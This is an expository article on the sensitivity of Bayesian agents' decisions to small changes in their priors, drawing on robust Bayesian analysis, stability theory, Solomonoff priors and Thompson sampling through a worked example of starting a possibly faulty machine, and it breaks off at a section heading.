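# How small changes in a Bayesian agent's prior change what it does

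## Bayesian agents, priors and what counts as a small change

A Bayesian agent is an idealized decision-maker that assigns probabilities to a set of hypotheses about the world, revises them by Bayes' theorem as evidence comes in, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. Its prior is the set of probabilities it starts with, before any evidence. Statisticians, economists and philosophers use the model as a standard of rational belief and choice, and computer scientists have built theories of general learning on it. The model does not specify the prior, so two agents can follow all of its rules, see the same evidence and still act differently. Agents with nearly the same prior often act nearly alike, but in some cases one does the opposite of the other and never finds out that it was wrong.

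The problem arises in practice because nobody knows their own prior exactly. Bruno de Finetti, a founder of the subjective theory of probability, held that "any opinion (so much more the initial one) is only vaguely acceptable". Kadane and Chuang (1976) open *Stable Decision Problems* with that remark and add that a Bayesian who reports a prior and a loss function generally means both only approximately, and hopes that the errors will cause little loss. Leonard Savage, Ward Edwards and Harold Lindman had already looked in 1963 for conditions under which the data are precise enough to outweigh a rough prior. Such work is now called robust Bayesian analysis, which Berger, in *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis*, defines as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs.

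Roughness in specifying a prior can matter a good deal. Suppose an expert says only that an unknown quantity is as likely to lie above 0 as below it, and as likely to lie between −1 and 1 as outside that range. A bell curve and a Cauchy distribution, which has much fatter tails, can both fit that description. If a measurement with a standard error of 1 then gives a value of 10, the estimate is 6.87 with the bell curve and 9.80 with the Cauchy, even though the expert could not have told the two priors apart.

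de Finetti (1974), in *Bayesianism*, uses the statistician Abraham Wald's result that every admissible decision rule maximizes expected utility under some prior. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every case and better in at least one. Someone who picks an admissible rule has therefore in effect picked a prior, even without meaning to.

Another difficulty is that some priors can be defined exactly but not computed. Solomonoff's prior, described below, is the best-known example. Anyone who wants to use it has to approximate it, and then needs to know whether an agent with nearly the right prior does nearly the right thing.

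### The parts of the agent

A machine is either sound or faulty. Starting it yields +1 if it is sound and −99 if it is faulty, and starting a faulty machine destroys it permanently. Leaving it off yields 0. Two agents face this choice and differ only in the probability they assign to a fault, which is 0.009 for the bolder agent and 0.011 for the warier agent.

A hypothesis ν is a rule that gives a probability ν(x) to every body of evidence x that the agent might see. "The machine is faulty" becomes a hypothesis in this sense once it comes with a probability for each possible observation, such as a rattle. The prior gives each hypothesis a weight w(ν), and the weights add up to 1:

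Σ w(ν) = 1

To forecast what it will see, the agent averages all its hypotheses, each counted by its weight. This average is the mixture, ξ:

ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x)

Once the agent has seen x, Bayes' theorem turns the prior into the posterior:

w(ν | x) = w(ν) · ν(x) / ξ(x)

If faulty machines rattle twice as often as sound ones, a rattle doubles the odds of a fault, and the bolder agent's probability of a fault rises from 0.009 to about 0.018.

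Let U(a, ν) stand for the average payoff of action a if ν is true. The expected utility of the action is then

EU(a) = Σ w(ν | x) · U(a, ν)

The machine calls for a single choice. An agent that acts many times needs a policy, a rule π that gives an action for every possible history h of actions and observations:

a = π(h)

It also needs a way to add up payoffs that arrive at different times. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, give the reward at step t a discount weight γ(t), which is never negative, and require that all these weights have a finite sum. Write Γ(t) for the sum from step t onward. The value of a policy under a hypothesis is its discounted average reward,

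V(π, ν) = E[γ(1)r(1) + γ(2)r(2) + …] / Γ(1)

where r(t) is the reward at step t and E averages over the histories that π and ν produce together. The Bayes-optimal policy is the one with the highest value under the agent's own mixture:

V(π, ξ) = Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν)

The horizon is the last step that counts, the smallest m for which

Γ(m+1) = 0

Many discount rules have no such last step but still give the far future little weight. Leike and Hutter show that, with rewards between 0 and 1, two policies that coincide for the first k steps differ in value by at most Γ(k+1)/Γ(1) in any environment, where Γ(t) is the total discount weight from step t onward. If each step counts 0.99 times as much as the one before, that limit is 0.37 after 100 steps and below 0.01 after 500. So when two agents' policies first differ at a late step, the policies have nearly the same value under either agent's prior.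 Policies that differ early can have very different values.

### Belief, expected utility and action

A change in an agent's prior can change its belief, the expected utility of its options and the action it takes, but a small change in one can come with a large change in another. The bolder and warier agents' beliefs differ by 0.002. The expected utility of starting the machine is +0.1 for the bolder agent and −0.1 for the warier one, a small difference on a scale from −99 to +1. Yet the bolder agent starts the machine and the warier one does not. Two agents who put the chance of a fault at 0.0001 and 0.005 differ in belief by more than twice as much, but both start the machine.

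Statisticians measure these effects separately. For belief, *Affine Gateaux Differentials and the von Mises Statistical Calculus* (2024) describes the usual practice of taking a set of priors and finding the range of some posterior quantity, such as the mean, across the set. It also measures the effect on expected loss as the rate at which that loss changes when the prior starts to shift toward an alternative. *Asymptotic global robustness in bayesian decision theory* lists three standard measures for cases where the loss function is in doubt: the range of the best actions, the range of the posterior expected loss, and the largest regret from acting on one loss function when the agent's real one is different.

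Doubt about the prior can be treated as doubt about the loss function, because expected utility depends on weights and payoffs only through their products. Multiplying a hypothesis's weight by ten changes the ranking of actions in the same way as multiplying every payoff under that hypothesis by ten. For an agent deciding about the machine, a thousandfold error in the chance of a fault is as serious as a thousandfold error in the damage from one.

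When payoffs are unbounded, a tiny change in a prior can greatly change expected utility. Kadane and Chuang consider an agent that must guess an unknown number and whose loss is the square of its error, so its best guess is the mean of its distribution. They start from any distribution with finite variance and move 1/n of the probability onto the value n. At n = 1,000, this moves a thousandth of the probability but raises the mean by about 1. As n grows, the two distributions become almost identical, but the best guesses stay about 1 apart. Estimation with squared error on the entire number line is therefore unstable for any prior with finite variance. Kadane and Chuang also prove that if the loss is bounded and varies continuously with the unknown quantity, uniformly across the available decisions, the extra expected loss from acting on a slightly wrong prior shrinks to zero as the error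 in the prior does.

An agent can be wrong about what its hypotheses predict as well as about how much weight they deserve. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, measure sensitivity to each kind of error separately. Sensitivity to errors in the posterior vanishes once learning has removed the uncertainty about the parameters, but sensitivity to errors in the likelihood (the probability each hypothesis gives to the data) remains. The distinction matters much less for an agent whose hypotheses include every computable rule, because doubt about what a hypothesis should predict is then doubt about which of two listed hypotheses is right, and so about their weights.

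### Measuring the change

Total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. For two priors w and w′ it comes to

TV(w, w′) = ½ Σ |w(ν) − w′(ν)|

The bolder and the warier agent's priors are 0.002 apart in total variation (TV) distance. Before any evidence, two agents' forecasts of an event can differ by at most the TV distance between their priors, because each forecast is an average of numbers between 0 and 1, weighted by the agent's prior.

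TV is the natural measure for a person who is, say, 99 per cent sure that they wrote down the right prior. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, model this uncertainty with priors of the form (1 − ε)π₀ + εq, where π₀ is the stated prior, q is a contamination and ε is the amount of error the person thinks possible. All such priors lie within ε of π₀ in TV, but the weight they give a hypothesis can differ from its weight under π₀ by a large factor. If ε = 0.001 and π₀ gives a hypothesis a weight of one in a million, contamination can lower that weight by at most a tenth of a per cent but can raise it about a thousandfold.

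The ratio of weights is what log-odds capture. The log-odds of a hypothesis with weight w are

L(w) = ln[w / (1 − w)]

and the distance between two agents is the difference between their log-odds. Evidence adds to log-odds, which makes them the convenient scale for following a disagreement through an update. Chan and Darwiche (2011), in *When do Numbers Really Matter?*, give an example from a belief network, a diagram of linked variables with a table of probabilities for each. The network models a building's fire alarm. People report that others are leaving the building, and nobody sees smoke. Raising the prior probability that someone tampered with the alarm from 0.02 to 0.036 raises its posterior from 0.50 to 0.65. The gap has grown from 0.016 to 0.15, about ninefold, while in log-odds it is about 0.6 both before and after. Chan and Darwiche prove a general bound of the same kind: changing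 the probability of one yes-or-no variable never moves the log-odds of a conclusion elsewhere in the network by more than it moves the variable's own log-odds.

TV offers no such guarantee, and a second example from Chan and Darwiche shows how badly it can fail. An agent gives claim X probability ε, so that X is almost certainly false, and claim Y probability 1 − ε. It then learns that X and Y are either both true or both false. These two cases were equally likely beforehand, so the probability of Y falls to one half. Had the agent given X a probability of exactly 0, it would now be certain that Y is false. The two starting probabilities for X differ by only ε, which can be arbitrarily small, but the resulting probabilities for Y differ by a half. In log-odds, the starting probabilities are infinitely far apart. *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* (2013) notes that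 assigning 0 can have a drastically different effect from assigning 0.01, and argues that the vagueness in people's stated probabilities is more nearly uniform in log-odds than in plain probability.

The remaining measure comes from Solomonoff's prior. Ray Solomonoff's idea, from the 1960s, was to admit every hypothesis that a computer program can specify and to give more weight to those with shorter programs. The length of a program depends on the language, so one first chooses a universal Turing machine (UTM), a machine that can run any program. If K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν on that machine, the weight is roughly

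w(ν) ≈ 2^(−K(ν))

Each extra bit in a hypothesis's shortest program halves its weight. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is the Bayes-optimal agent with a prior of this kind over all computable environments. Switching to another universal Turing machine (UTM) changes the length of every shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, so it changes every weight by at most a fixed factor. This bound depends on how the weights are defined. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* examines a closely related prior that weights a hypothesis by the chance that random code would encode it, which counts all of its programs and not only the shortest. It finds that no fixed factor limits how much those weights can change when the machine changes.

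No algorithm can compute Solomonoff's prior exactly. An algorithm can approach the prior's values from below, raising its estimate as it finds more programs that fit the data, but the user cannot always know how close the estimate is.

For any prior, then, one can express a change of weight as a change in program length:

extra bits = log₂[w(ν) / w′(ν)]

A positive result means that ν got a longer program and a smaller weight. The table shows the size of the change in each measure for a few cases, with TV computed assuming that the other hypotheses absorb the difference in proportion to their weights. The first two rows are comparisons that Chan and Darwiche use.

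| Change in weight | TV | Log-odds | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 to 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.205 | 0.17 |
| 0.10 to 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.462 | 0.58 |
| 0.009 to 0.011 | 0.002 | 0.203 | 0.29 |
| 0.001 to 0.000001 | 0.000999 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.999 to 0.999999 | 0.000999 | 6.9 | 0.001 |
| 0.000001 to 0 | 0.000001 | infinite | infinite |

Moving a hypothesis's weight from 0.001 to 0.000001 is a tiny change in TV, half the gap between the bolder and the warier agent. But it changes the odds by a factor of 1,000, which an agent would need strong evidence to overcome. In program length the change is ten bits, not much more than one character of ordinary text takes up in a computer's memory. The row beneath shows the same change for the rival hypothesis, which gains the weight the other loses. TV and log-odds are the same as before, but the change in bits is almost zero, because bits measure a hypothesis's weight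 against 1 and not against its rivals. A claim that two priors agree "to within a few bits" therefore limits how much they can differ on the odds between any two hypotheses only if it holds for every hypothesis, including the improbable ones.

The bolder and the warier agent are close on all these scales. Their gap in log-odds is about the same as the gap between probabilities of 0.40 and 0.45, which few people would argue over. The gap is 0.29 bits, less than the one bit by which two programs of different lengths must differ at minimum.

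## Why a small change of belief can reverse a choice

The bolder and the warier agent choose differently because of how expected utility depends on belief. The same kind of reversal can happen to any agent that chooses from a finite list of actions. This dependence also limits how much expected utility the reversal can lose, provided we calculate the loss using either agent's own prior.

### Value is continuous and action is not

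Let p be the agent's probability that the machine is faulty. Starting it pays +1 with probability 1 − p and −99 with probability p, so

EU(start) = (1 − p) · 1 + p · (−99) = 1 − 100p

On a graph with p along the bottom, the expected value of starting the machine is a straight line that falls from 1 at p = 0 to −99 at p = 1, and the value of leaving it off is a flat line at 0. The lines cross at p = 0.01, so starting is better below that threshold and leaving the machine off is better above it. The bolder agent, at 0.009, and the warier agent, at 0.011, are on opposite sides of the threshold, so the bolder agent expects +0.10 from starting and the warier one expects −0.10.

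The best expected utility the agent can get at a given p is the height of whichever line is on top:

V*(p) = max(1 − 100p, 0)

V* falls steadily until p reaches 0.01 and stays at 0 from there on. It is continuous, with a kink at the threshold. The best action, however, switches abruptly there between starting the machine and leaving it off, because the list has no action in between.

With any number of hypotheses, the expected utility of an action is still a weighted sum, Σ w(ν) · U(a, ν), so it is linear in the weights. At each belief, V* is the largest value among these linear functions. With finitely many actions and hypotheses, V* is continuous. It is also convex, which means its value at the average of two beliefs is never above the average of its values at those beliefs, so free information never lowers expected utility. For example, an agent at p = 0.01 expects 0 from either action.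 If a free test would move it to 0.009 or 0.011 with equal chances, it could expect 0.05, because half the time it would start the machine with an expected gain of 0.10, and otherwise it would expect 0.

Linearity also means that if an action is best at two beliefs, it is best at every average of the two, so the beliefs at which it is best form a single region without gaps. A small change in the prior does not affect the choice of an agent well inside a region, but any change in the right direction, however small, is enough to reverse the choice of an agent on the border.

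Adding options moves the borders between choices and makes the actions on either side of a border less different. Suppose the owner can also run the machine at half speed, which pays 0.4 if it is sound and −20 if it is faulty. The expected utility of half speed is 0.4 − 20.4p, which is higher than that of either other action for every p between about 0.0075 and 0.0196. The bolder and the warier agent now both choose half speed. But two agents with p = 0.007 and p = 0.008, who would both have chosen full speed without the new option, now choose full speed and half speed respectively.

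### What acting on the wrong prior costs

Suppose that every payoff lies in an interval of length R. For the machine, R is 100. Take two priors, w and w′, and write EU(a, w) for the expected utility of action a under w. For any one action,

EU(a, w) − EU(a, w′) = Σ [w(ν) − w′(ν)] · U(a, ν)

The differences in the brackets add up to 0, so subtracting the lowest possible payoff from every U(a, ν) doesn't change the sum. The payoffs then run from 0 to R. The positive differences add up to TV(w, w′), and each is multiplied by at most R, so the sum is at most R · TV(w, w′). Swapping w and w′ gives the same bound in the other direction.

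Now let a be the best action under w and a′ the best under w′. Under w, the action a′ is worth at least V*(w′) − R · TV, and a is worth at least as much as a′. The same reasoning works from the other side, so

|V*(w) − V*(w′)| ≤ R · TV(w, w′)

The second bound concerns an agent whose real prior is w but who acts on w′, perhaps because w′ is the nearest thing it can compute. It takes a′ when it should have taken a. Moving from w to w′ lowers the value of a by at most R · TV. Under w′, a′ is at least as good as a. Moving back to w lowers the value of a′ by at most another R · TV. The agent's regret, computed under its real prior w, therefore satisfies

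V*(w) − EU(a′, w) ≤ 2R · TV(w, w′)

TV between the two agents' priors is 0.002, so their values can differ by at most 0.2 and regret can be at most 0.4. Their values actually differ by 0.10, since V* is 0.10 for the bolder agent and 0 for the warier one. If either agent copied the other, its regret under its own prior would also be 0.10.

In other problems, the loss reaches the limit of 0.4 exactly. Suppose one bet pays 100 on heads and 0 on tails, and another pays the reverse. An agent that gives heads a probability of 0.5 is indifferent and may bet on tails. An agent at 0.502 that copies it expects 49.8 instead of the 50.2 it would get on average by betting on heads. The priors are again 0.002 apart, but here each bet has the best payoff under one hypothesis and the worst under the other, and one agent is exactly indifferent between them.

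The bounds also hold when a is a whole policy, because a policy, like a single act, has one expected payoff under each hypothesis. Kara and Yüksel (2018), in *Robustness to incorrect priors in partially observed stochastic control*, prove the bound on value for a controller that sees a noisy signal before it acts. Their formula uses the largest absolute cost and a distance equal to twice TV, and it becomes R · TV if one shifts the costs to centre on zero. The bound holds because passing both priors through the same noisy sensor produces joint distributions of state and signal that are exactly as far apart as the priors. It averages over all possible signals, so it need not hold after any particular one.

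The bounds are also averages over hypotheses, so a small bound does not rule out a large loss if a particular hypothesis is true. The warier agent expects to lose only 0.10 by starting the machine, because it assigns probability 0.011 to losing 99 and 0.989 to gaining 1. But if the machine is faulty, starting it loses 99, almost the whole range of payoffs. Someone who thinks the machine is as likely to be faulty as sound would expect to lose 49. So an agent may have a prior very close to the right one, and a tiny regret under the right one, and still be about to do something ruinous if a hypothesis with probability 0.01 is true.

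TV distance can also overstate the risk that a choice will reverse. Two agents may agree on the chance of a fault but be certain that different factories built the machine. Their priors are then at a TV distance of 1, yet they make the same choice. For this reason, Watson and Holmes (2014), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, study only errors about the unknowns that enter the loss function. This also makes the analysis practical for models with very many parameters.

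Pierce and Folks (1969), in *Sensitivity of Bayes Procedures to the Prior Distribution*, look for the smallest change in the prior that would put the original decision's expected loss a chosen amount above that of the best decision. If that amount is 0.5, the bolder agent's probability of a fault would have to rise by 0.006, to 0.015. Starting the machine stops being the best choice after a change of 0.001, but its expected loss stays within 0.5 of the best choice's for any change smaller than 0.006.

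### Stable decision problems

Kadane and Chuang's definition of stable decision problems also separates loss from choice. It pairs a loss function V with an opinion H, which may be a prior or a posterior. Two sequences of opinions approach H: Gₙ, which the agent writes down, and Fₙ, which it really believes. The agent picks a decision whose expected loss under Gₙ is within ε of the lowest possible. The pair is strongly stable if the decision's regret under Fₙ goes to zero, as n grows and then ε shrinks, for every choice of the sequences and of the near-best decisions. If only some particular near-best decisions achieve this, the pair is weakly stable. Otherwise it is unstable. Letting the loss function vary slightly as well does not change this classification, provided that the variations shrink uniformly.

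The machine problem is strongly stable by this definition even for an agent exactly at p = 0.01. The agent's action may flip back and forth as its opinion wavers, but the regret goes to zero.

Kadane and Chuang use weak convergence, a looser notion of closeness than TV. Two distributions on a number line are close in this sense if you can turn one into the other by moving a little probability any distance and the rest a very short distance. In TV, shifting a lump of probability by a thousandth of a millimetre counts as much as shifting it by a kilometre. Weak convergence suits opinions about measured quantities, which are never exact to the last decimal, but it makes stability harder to achieve.

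Suppose the machine is faulty exactly when a crack in its casing is longer than 10 mm. The agent gives a probability of 0.975 to shorter cracks, 0.02 to a crack of exactly 10 mm and 0.005 to longer ones. Starting then has an expected utility of +0.5. If that 0.02 really belongs at 10.001 mm, the probability of a fault is 0.025 and starting has an expected utility of −1.5. The regret from starting stays at 1.5 however close to 10 mm the true location is, as long as it is above 10 mm. Kadane and Chuang show that a two-action problem of this type is unstable only when a lump of probability lies exactly on the boundary and is large enough to move the belief across the threshold. The problem would be strongly stable if the agent spread the same 0.02 smoothly around 10 mm.

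The losses in the crack example are bounded, but the loss from starting the machine jumps at 10 mm, and the continuity condition in their theorem for bounded losses excludes such jumps. Under that condition, the expected losses of all decisions converge together as the opinion converges, and the three-step argument for 2R · TV then works with a small error in place of R · TV.

Even when the loss function is smooth and bounded, the loss from following a policy can jump as the unknown changes. Kara and Yüksel consider an unknown that is equally likely to be 1 or ½, a sensor that reports only whether the unknown is below ½, and a loss equal to the squared error of the agent's guess. The sensor gives the same reading for both values, so the agent's best guess is ¾ and its expected loss is 1/16. If the lower value is slightly less than ½, the sensor separates the two cases and the loss falls to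 0. The jump occurs because the policy depends on the sensor's reading, which changes at ½. Kara and Yüksel prove that weak closeness of the priors is enough to keep the lowest achievable expected losses close if the loss is bounded and continuous, the set of actions is compact, and the distribution of the sensor's readings shifts gradually with the unknown, as it does with bell-curve noise.

### Payoffs without a limit

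The bounds R · TV and 2R · TV are uninformative when R is infinite. In Kadane and Chuang's squared-error example, putting weight 1/n on the value n moves the best guess by about 1 even as n grows, so the regret does not shrink. *Robust Bayesian Choice* (Stanca, 2023) puts the weight 1/n on the value n² instead, which makes the regret grow. If the original opinion has mean 0 and variance 1, so that the best guess is 0 and the best expected utility is −1, the results are as follows.

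| Weight moved | Moved to | New best guess | New best expected utility | Regret from still guessing 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 | −901 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 | −990,001 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | about −999 million | 1,000,000 |

The priors in the last row differ by at most 0.001 in TV. The bounds still hold in every row, but they are useless because the payoff range grows roughly as n⁴ while TV shrinks only as 1/n.

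A small change of belief can also change how well the agent expects to do without changing its best action, the opposite of what happens with the machine. In a slightly simplified version of another example by Kara and Yüksel, an opinion puts probability 1/(2n) on each of √n and −√n, and the rest on 0. By symmetry, the best guess is 0 for every n. As n grows, the opinion approaches certainty that the value is 0. If that limiting opinion is correct, the agent's guess is always right, but it expects a squared error of 1 for every n when the actual error is 0.

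A decision can be stable even when the loss is unbounded. Kadane and Chuang prove that absolute error, the distance between guess and truth, is strongly stable whenever some guess has a finite expected loss. Moving weight 1/n to the point n² raises the expected loss of every guess by about n, so the value still moves without limit. But the losses all rise almost equally, because the absolute errors of two guesses 5 apart never differ by more than 5. The best guess is the median, which hardly moves, and the regret goes to zero. Regret therefore depends on how far the difference between two actions' payoffs can grow, not on how large the payoffs are.

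A loss that grows no faster than absolute error can still be unstable if it is lopsided. In another of Kadane and Chuang's examples, the loss from guessing too low is the size of the error, while the loss from guessing too high is never more than 1. Suppose the agent assigns probability 1/n to a value 2n above its current guess. Keeping that guess adds 2 to its expected loss, but raising it by 2n adds at most about 1, because the loss from guessing too high is capped. A tiny probability should therefore make the agent raise its guess enormously, and an agent that ignores it has a regret of at least 1, however small the probability is.

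### Stability of the choice itself

Later researchers asked when the decision stabilizes, as well as the loss. Kadane and Srinivasan (1996), in *Bayesian Robustness and Stability*, separate two cases that the original definition covers together. In the simpler case, the agent acts on a fixed prior, and its real prior converges to it. In the more demanding case, the prior the agent acts on varies too. Kadane and Srinivasan regard the second case as the right setting for decisions computed by random simulation, where the computer uses an approximation that changes from run to run.

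For the simpler case they use a theorem of Gabriella Salinetti. When the data keep the product of loss and likelihood bounded and the loss satisfies a mild continuity condition, stability holds if and only if near-best decisions for nearby priors stay within a bounded range. The table above shows how this can fail, since the best guess goes to infinity as the prior converges.

If the loss is also smooth and strictly convex, so that it curves upward everywhere, Kadane and Srinivasan prove that the best decision has a derivative with respect to the prior. For squared error and no data, the formula is easy to see. Shifting a share ε of the prior to another distribution q moves the best guess by

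ε · (mean of q − present guess)

An agent with a continuum of options can therefore respond to a slightly different prior with a slightly different action. The jump at 0.01 occurs because the agent has only two options. Kadane and Srinivasan propose the largest such derivative, over a set of plausible alternatives q, as an index of sensitivity. Salinetti objected in a published discussion that agents compare decisions by their losses, so the index should measure the change in expected loss instead. Kadane and Srinivasan agreed that expected loss was a very important criterion. The objection matters in the machine problem because the action changes completely at the threshold while the expected utility barely changes.

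Stanca calls a decision problem robust if the best attainable expected utility varies continuously with the prior, where closeness between priors is defined by weak convergence. He calls it strongly robust if near-best options for nearby priors also converge to a best option. An economist can't test this by giving a person a slightly different belief, but can alter the options. For any option and any nearby prior, Stanca builds a version of the option that pays a fixed amount on some event and is otherwise unchanged. He sizes the event so that the altered option's expected utility under the person's actual prior equals the original option's expected utility under the nearby prior. The event's probability shrinks to zero as the nearby prior approaches the actual one. His main theorem is that a problem is robust if and only if, for every such sequence of alterations, some near-best choices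 among the altered options approach a best original option. The theorem assumes that each option has bounded and continuous payoffs, that a best option exists, and that the prior gives no single state positive probability.

In one of Stanca's examples, an investor with logarithmic utility divides money between a safe asset that pays 1/3 and a risky one whose payoff is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The best share for the risky asset is about 71.63 per cent. The altered prior adds a 1/n chance that the risky asset is certain to pay 1. The choice would be unstable if the investor's best share stayed far from 71.63 per cent as n grew. Stanca proves that this cannot happen when the set of options is compact, as any finite set is, and that the choice is strongly robust when only one option is best. In the machine example, too, the value is continuous everywhere, and the choice is unsettled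 only at p = 0.01, where both actions are best.

Stanca also gives a formula for the rate at which the value changes as the prior starts to shift. When the best option is unique, the rate is the expected utility of that option under the alternative prior minus its expected utility under the present one. If the alternative prior assigns probability 1 to a fault, the bolder agent's rate is −99 − 0.1 = −99.1. The warier agent's rate is 0, because it leaves the machine off and a fault then doesn't change its utility.

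### Rules that change gradually

An agent could avoid the jump by choosing at random, with probabilities that follow its beliefs. Thompson sampling does this by drawing one hypothesis from the posterior and acting as if it were true. It would leave the machine off with probability p and start it otherwise. The bolder agent would then start it 99.1 per cent of the time and the warier one 98.9 per cent, so the two would behave almost identically. But these probabilities don't depend on the stakes. At p = 0.05, starting the machine has an expected utility of −4 and leaving it off has 0, yet Thompson sampling would still start it 95 per cent of the time, for an expected utility of −3.8.

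Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, study what a wrong prior costs such a rule. The agent chooses among actions for H rounds, and the average rewards of any two actions differ by at most B. The expected total reward of Thompson sampling with the wrong prior differs from its reward with the right one by at most

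2H² · TV · B

The proof needs only that a small change in the posterior produces a proportionally small change in the probabilities of the actions. A rule that always takes a certain action if the prior gives any probability to that action being best fails this condition, because its behavior changes completely when that probability goes from 0 to one in a billion. A Bayes-optimal agent also fails it, because it switches actions at thresholds.

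Yet the Bayes-optimal agent has the better guarantee. Over H rounds, two policies can differ by at most H · B in total reward under any hypothesis, so by the argument for 2R · TV, its regret is at most 2H · B · TV. With a TV of 0.002, rewards between 0 and 1, and 100 rounds, that is 0.4 out of a possible 100, while the limit for Thompson sampling is 40. In each round, the wrong prior has a small chance of changing the action that Thompson sampling draws, and one changed action can affect everything the agent sees and does afterwards. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the factor H² in Thompson sampling's limit is unavoidable for the worst priors, up to a constant. The Bayes-optimal agent can also take a different path from early on, but because it chooses its whole policy to be best under a nearby prior, its expected loss under the right one cannot be large.

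## What evidence does to a difference between priors

The limits on loss in the previous section hold before the agent sees anything, or on average over everything it might see. But a single observation can bring two agents with similar priors closer to agreement, or leave one ready to start the machine while the other expects a disaster. Bayes' theorem in odds form explains both effects.

### The gap in log-odds stays the same

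When an agent sees x, it multiplies its odds of a fault, p/(1 − p), by a likelihood ratio:

odds after x = odds before x · P(x | faulty) / P(x | sound)

After observing x, the agent adds ln[P(x | faulty) / P(x | sound)] to its log-odds. This amount depends on what the two hypotheses predict, not on the prior. Two agents who agree about the predictions therefore add the same amount from the same observation, and the gap between their log-odds never changes.

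Suppose the owner can test the machine before starting it. A sound machine always passes the test and a faulty one passes half the time, so each pass halves the odds of a fault. One pass lowers the warier agent's probability of a fault from 0.011 to about 0.0055, below the threshold of 0.01, so it now starts the machine, as the bolder agent does. An agent that begins at 0.5 needs seven passes, because its probability of a fault is still 1/65, or about 0.015, after six and falls to 1/129, or about 0.008, after seven.

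| Passes | Warier agent | Doubtful agent | Difference in probability | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.011 | 0.5 | 0.489 | 4.50 |
| 1 | 0.0055 | 0.333 | 0.328 | 4.50 |
| 4 | 0.0007 | 0.059 | 0.058 | 4.50 |
| 7 | 0.00009 | 0.0078 | 0.0077 | 4.50 |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 4.50 |

The two probabilities converge only because both approach 0. The doubtful agent's odds of a fault remain 90 times the warier agent's. Each pass lowers the log-odds by 0.69, so the doubtful agent stays about six and a half passes behind however long the testing goes on. Higher stakes make the agents disagree again. If starting a faulty machine cost 9,999 instead of 99, the threshold would be 0.0001, and the warier agent would need seven passes and the doubtful one fourteen.

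A failed test removes the gap at once, because sound machines never fail, so both agents become certain there is a fault. Passed tests don't change the odds of a fault that no test can reveal.

The gap in log-odds also limits how far evidence can drive two agents apart. Seven separate rattles, each of which doubles the odds of a fault, take the bolder and the warier agent to 0.54 and 0.59. The difference between them has grown from 0.002 to 0.05, and it can hardly grow any further. For a log-odds gap of g, the difference in probability is largest when the two probabilities lie equally far on either side of one half, where it equals

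tanh(g/4)

When the gap g between two agents' log-odds is small, their probabilities can differ by at most about g/4. The bolder and the warier agent are 0.203 apart in log-odds, so their probabilities can't differ by more than 0.051, whatever the evidence.

### How a surprise magnifies a difference

When two priors are close in TV but far apart in log-odds, evidence can separate the agents almost completely. Suppose that one particular fault makes a machine whistle every time, while a machine without it whistles once in 10,000 starts of its test cycle. An agent gives the fault a weight of 0.001. If the machine whistles in its test cycle, the weight becomes

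0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 · 0.0001) ≈ 0.91

A second agent gives the fault a prior weight of 0.000001, so the two agents' priors are less than 0.001 apart in total variation distance but 6.9 apart in log-odds. After the whistle, the second agent's weight on the fault is 0.0099, just below the threshold, so it starts the machine. The first agent would expect to lose about 90 by starting it.

However, the first agent gives a whistle a probability of only 0.0011, and if the machine stays silent, both agents rule out the fault and agree. Averaged over the two cases using the first agent's probabilities, their posteriors are about 0.001 apart, no more than the distance between their priors.

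Simchowitz and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind, which they call the fundamental de-conditioning lemma. Let two agents have priors w and w′ and agree on what each hypothesis predicts. Then

E[TV(w(· | x), w′(· | x))] ≤ 2 · TV(w, w′)

where the average runs over the evidence x with the probabilities ξ(x) of the first agent's mixture.

The proof uses an imaginary hybrid agent that expects evidence as the first agent does but draws conclusions from it as the second agent does. Each agent has a joint distribution over hypotheses and evidence:

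- the first agent's is ξ(x) · w(ν | x), which equals w(ν) · ν(x);
- the second agent's is ξ′(x) · w′(ν | x), which equals w′(ν) · ν(x);
- the hybrid's is ξ(x) · w′(ν | x).

The first agent and the hybrid assign the same probabilities to all evidence, so the TV distance between their joint distributions equals the average on the left of the lemma. By the triangle inequality, it is at most the distance from the first agent to the second plus the distance from the second to the hybrid. The joint distributions of the first and second agents share the factor ν(x), so the distance between them is TV(w, w′). The second agent and the hybrid differ only in their forecasts of the evidence, and two agents' forecasts are never further apart than their priors. Both distances are therefore at most TV(w, w′), so the average is at most 2 TV(w, w′).

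The factor of 2 is necessary. Suppose one agent gives probability 0.001 to the whistling fault, another gives 0.001 to a fault that makes the machine behave exactly like a fault-free one in every test, and whistles from other causes are almost unheard of. The first agent gives a whistle a probability of about 0.001. After a whistle, the distance between the agents' posteriors is almost 1. After silence, the first agent drops its fault while the second keeps its own at 0.001, so the distance is 0.001. Weighted by the first agent's probabilities, the average distance is about 0.001 + 0.999 · 0.001, almost exactly twice the 0.001 between the priors.

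The lemma holds for any amount of evidence, so Simchowitz and colleagues could apply it at every round of Thompson sampling. It also limits the chance of a large disagreement. If the priors are 0.001 apart, each agent gives a probability of at most 0.004 to evidence that would leave their posteriors 0.5 or more apart.

But these are the agent's own probabilities, and the agent may be wrong. If hypothesis ν is true, evidence x has probability ν(x), which is at most ξ(x)/w(ν). The average distance under ν is therefore at most 2 · TV(w, w′)/w(ν). For the whistling fault, with a weight of 0.001, this limit is about 2, which rules out nothing because the distance can't exceed 1. If the fault is present, the machine is certain to whistle, and the two agents are certain to end up 0.90 apart. The lemma guarantees that a small error in the prior has a small effect on average only if the agent already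 gives the true hypothesis a good deal of weight.

### When the data outweigh the prior

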